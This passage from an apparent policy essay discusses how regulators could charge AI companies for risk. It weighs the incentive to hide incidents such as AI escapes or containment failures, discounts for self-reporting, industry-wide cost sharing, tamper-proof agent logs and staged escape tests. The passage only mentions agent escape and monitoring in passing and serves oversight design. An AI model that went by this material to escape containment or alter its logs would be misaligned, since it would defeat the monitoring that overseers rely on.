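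The closest evidence about charges comes from workplace injury insurance. In the United States and Canada, many employers pay higher premiums if their workers make more injury claims. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon (2002), who surveyed firms in Quebec, found that such premiums led firms to invest more in safety but also to manage claims more aggressively, which lowers the number of claims without preventing injuries.

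The US Government Accountability Office (2009), in *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process*, surveyed health professionals who treat injured workers. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to provide less treatment than an injury required, so that the injury would not have to be recorded or would look less serious. The report lists higher insurance costs and the fear of losing contracts among the reasons employers leave injuries out of their records. The survey can't show how much of the pressure came from premiums.

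AI companies can be slow to report incidents even when no charge depends on the reports. In 2026, OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A charge that rose with each report would give companies another reason to wait. A regulator could reduce the benefit of waiting by backdating the charge to the event and adding interest.

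### Charging less for reported events

One remedy is to charge a company less for an event it reports than for one that someone else discovers. Suppose a reported double failure costs the company half of the $1.67 million. If inspectors find 20% of hidden events, the extra penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than hiding falls from $6.7 million to $2.5 million. If they find at least half, no extra penalty is needed.

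The discount should apply to the payment, not the risk estimate. A reported escape is as strong evidence of weak containment as a discovered one, so both should count fully when the regulator updates the forecast. To make up for the lost revenue, the regulator could raise the basic charge for all companies. A company should get no discount if it reports an event only after a victim has announced it, as Hugging Face did with the July attack.

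Even with a discount, a company that reports an event is worse off than if nobody ever finds out about it. To remove that disadvantage, the regulator could spread the extra charge over the whole industry. With ten equal companies, each would pay about $167,000 for a double failure at any one of them. Hiding an event would then save a company much less, but so would preventing one. Companies would also have a reason to watch each other, although they may not be able to see much.

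Tamuz suggests that insurers could give hospitals and doctors a discount for taking part in a safety monitoring system, whatever it finds. An AI company could likewise pay a lower charge if it kept logs that its agents cannot change, staged escapes to test its monitoring and gave outside inspectors access. These measures improve the record and don't cost the company more when it finds a problem. But a company with excellent records can still be dangerous, so this discount should be small compared with the charge for the risk itself.

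Better detection reduces the need for large penalties. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI models, because both can reveal what developers do not disclose. If such protection raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed in the example without a discount would fall from $6.7 million to $1.7 million.

A regulator could also set charges without using the confidential reports it learns from. Tamuz notes that automatic surveillance, such as the FAA's system for detecting aircraft that fly too close together, gives more reliable counts than voluntary reports but less information about causes. Confidential reports have revealed unexpected dangers, including the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, which nearly made skilled pilots lose control even at the prescribed distance. Charges could depend on counts from protected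 logs and inspections, while engineers and researchers send confidential reports to a separate body that cannot charge anyone.

The confidential reports could help analysts add missing paths to the risk model, but analysts could not use them to set one company's charge. NASA's system removes the names of pilots and airlines, so nobody can use its data to trace a problem to a particular airline. Confidentiality also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. The reports about the Boeing 757 did not reach the right officials at the FAA until after several accidents.
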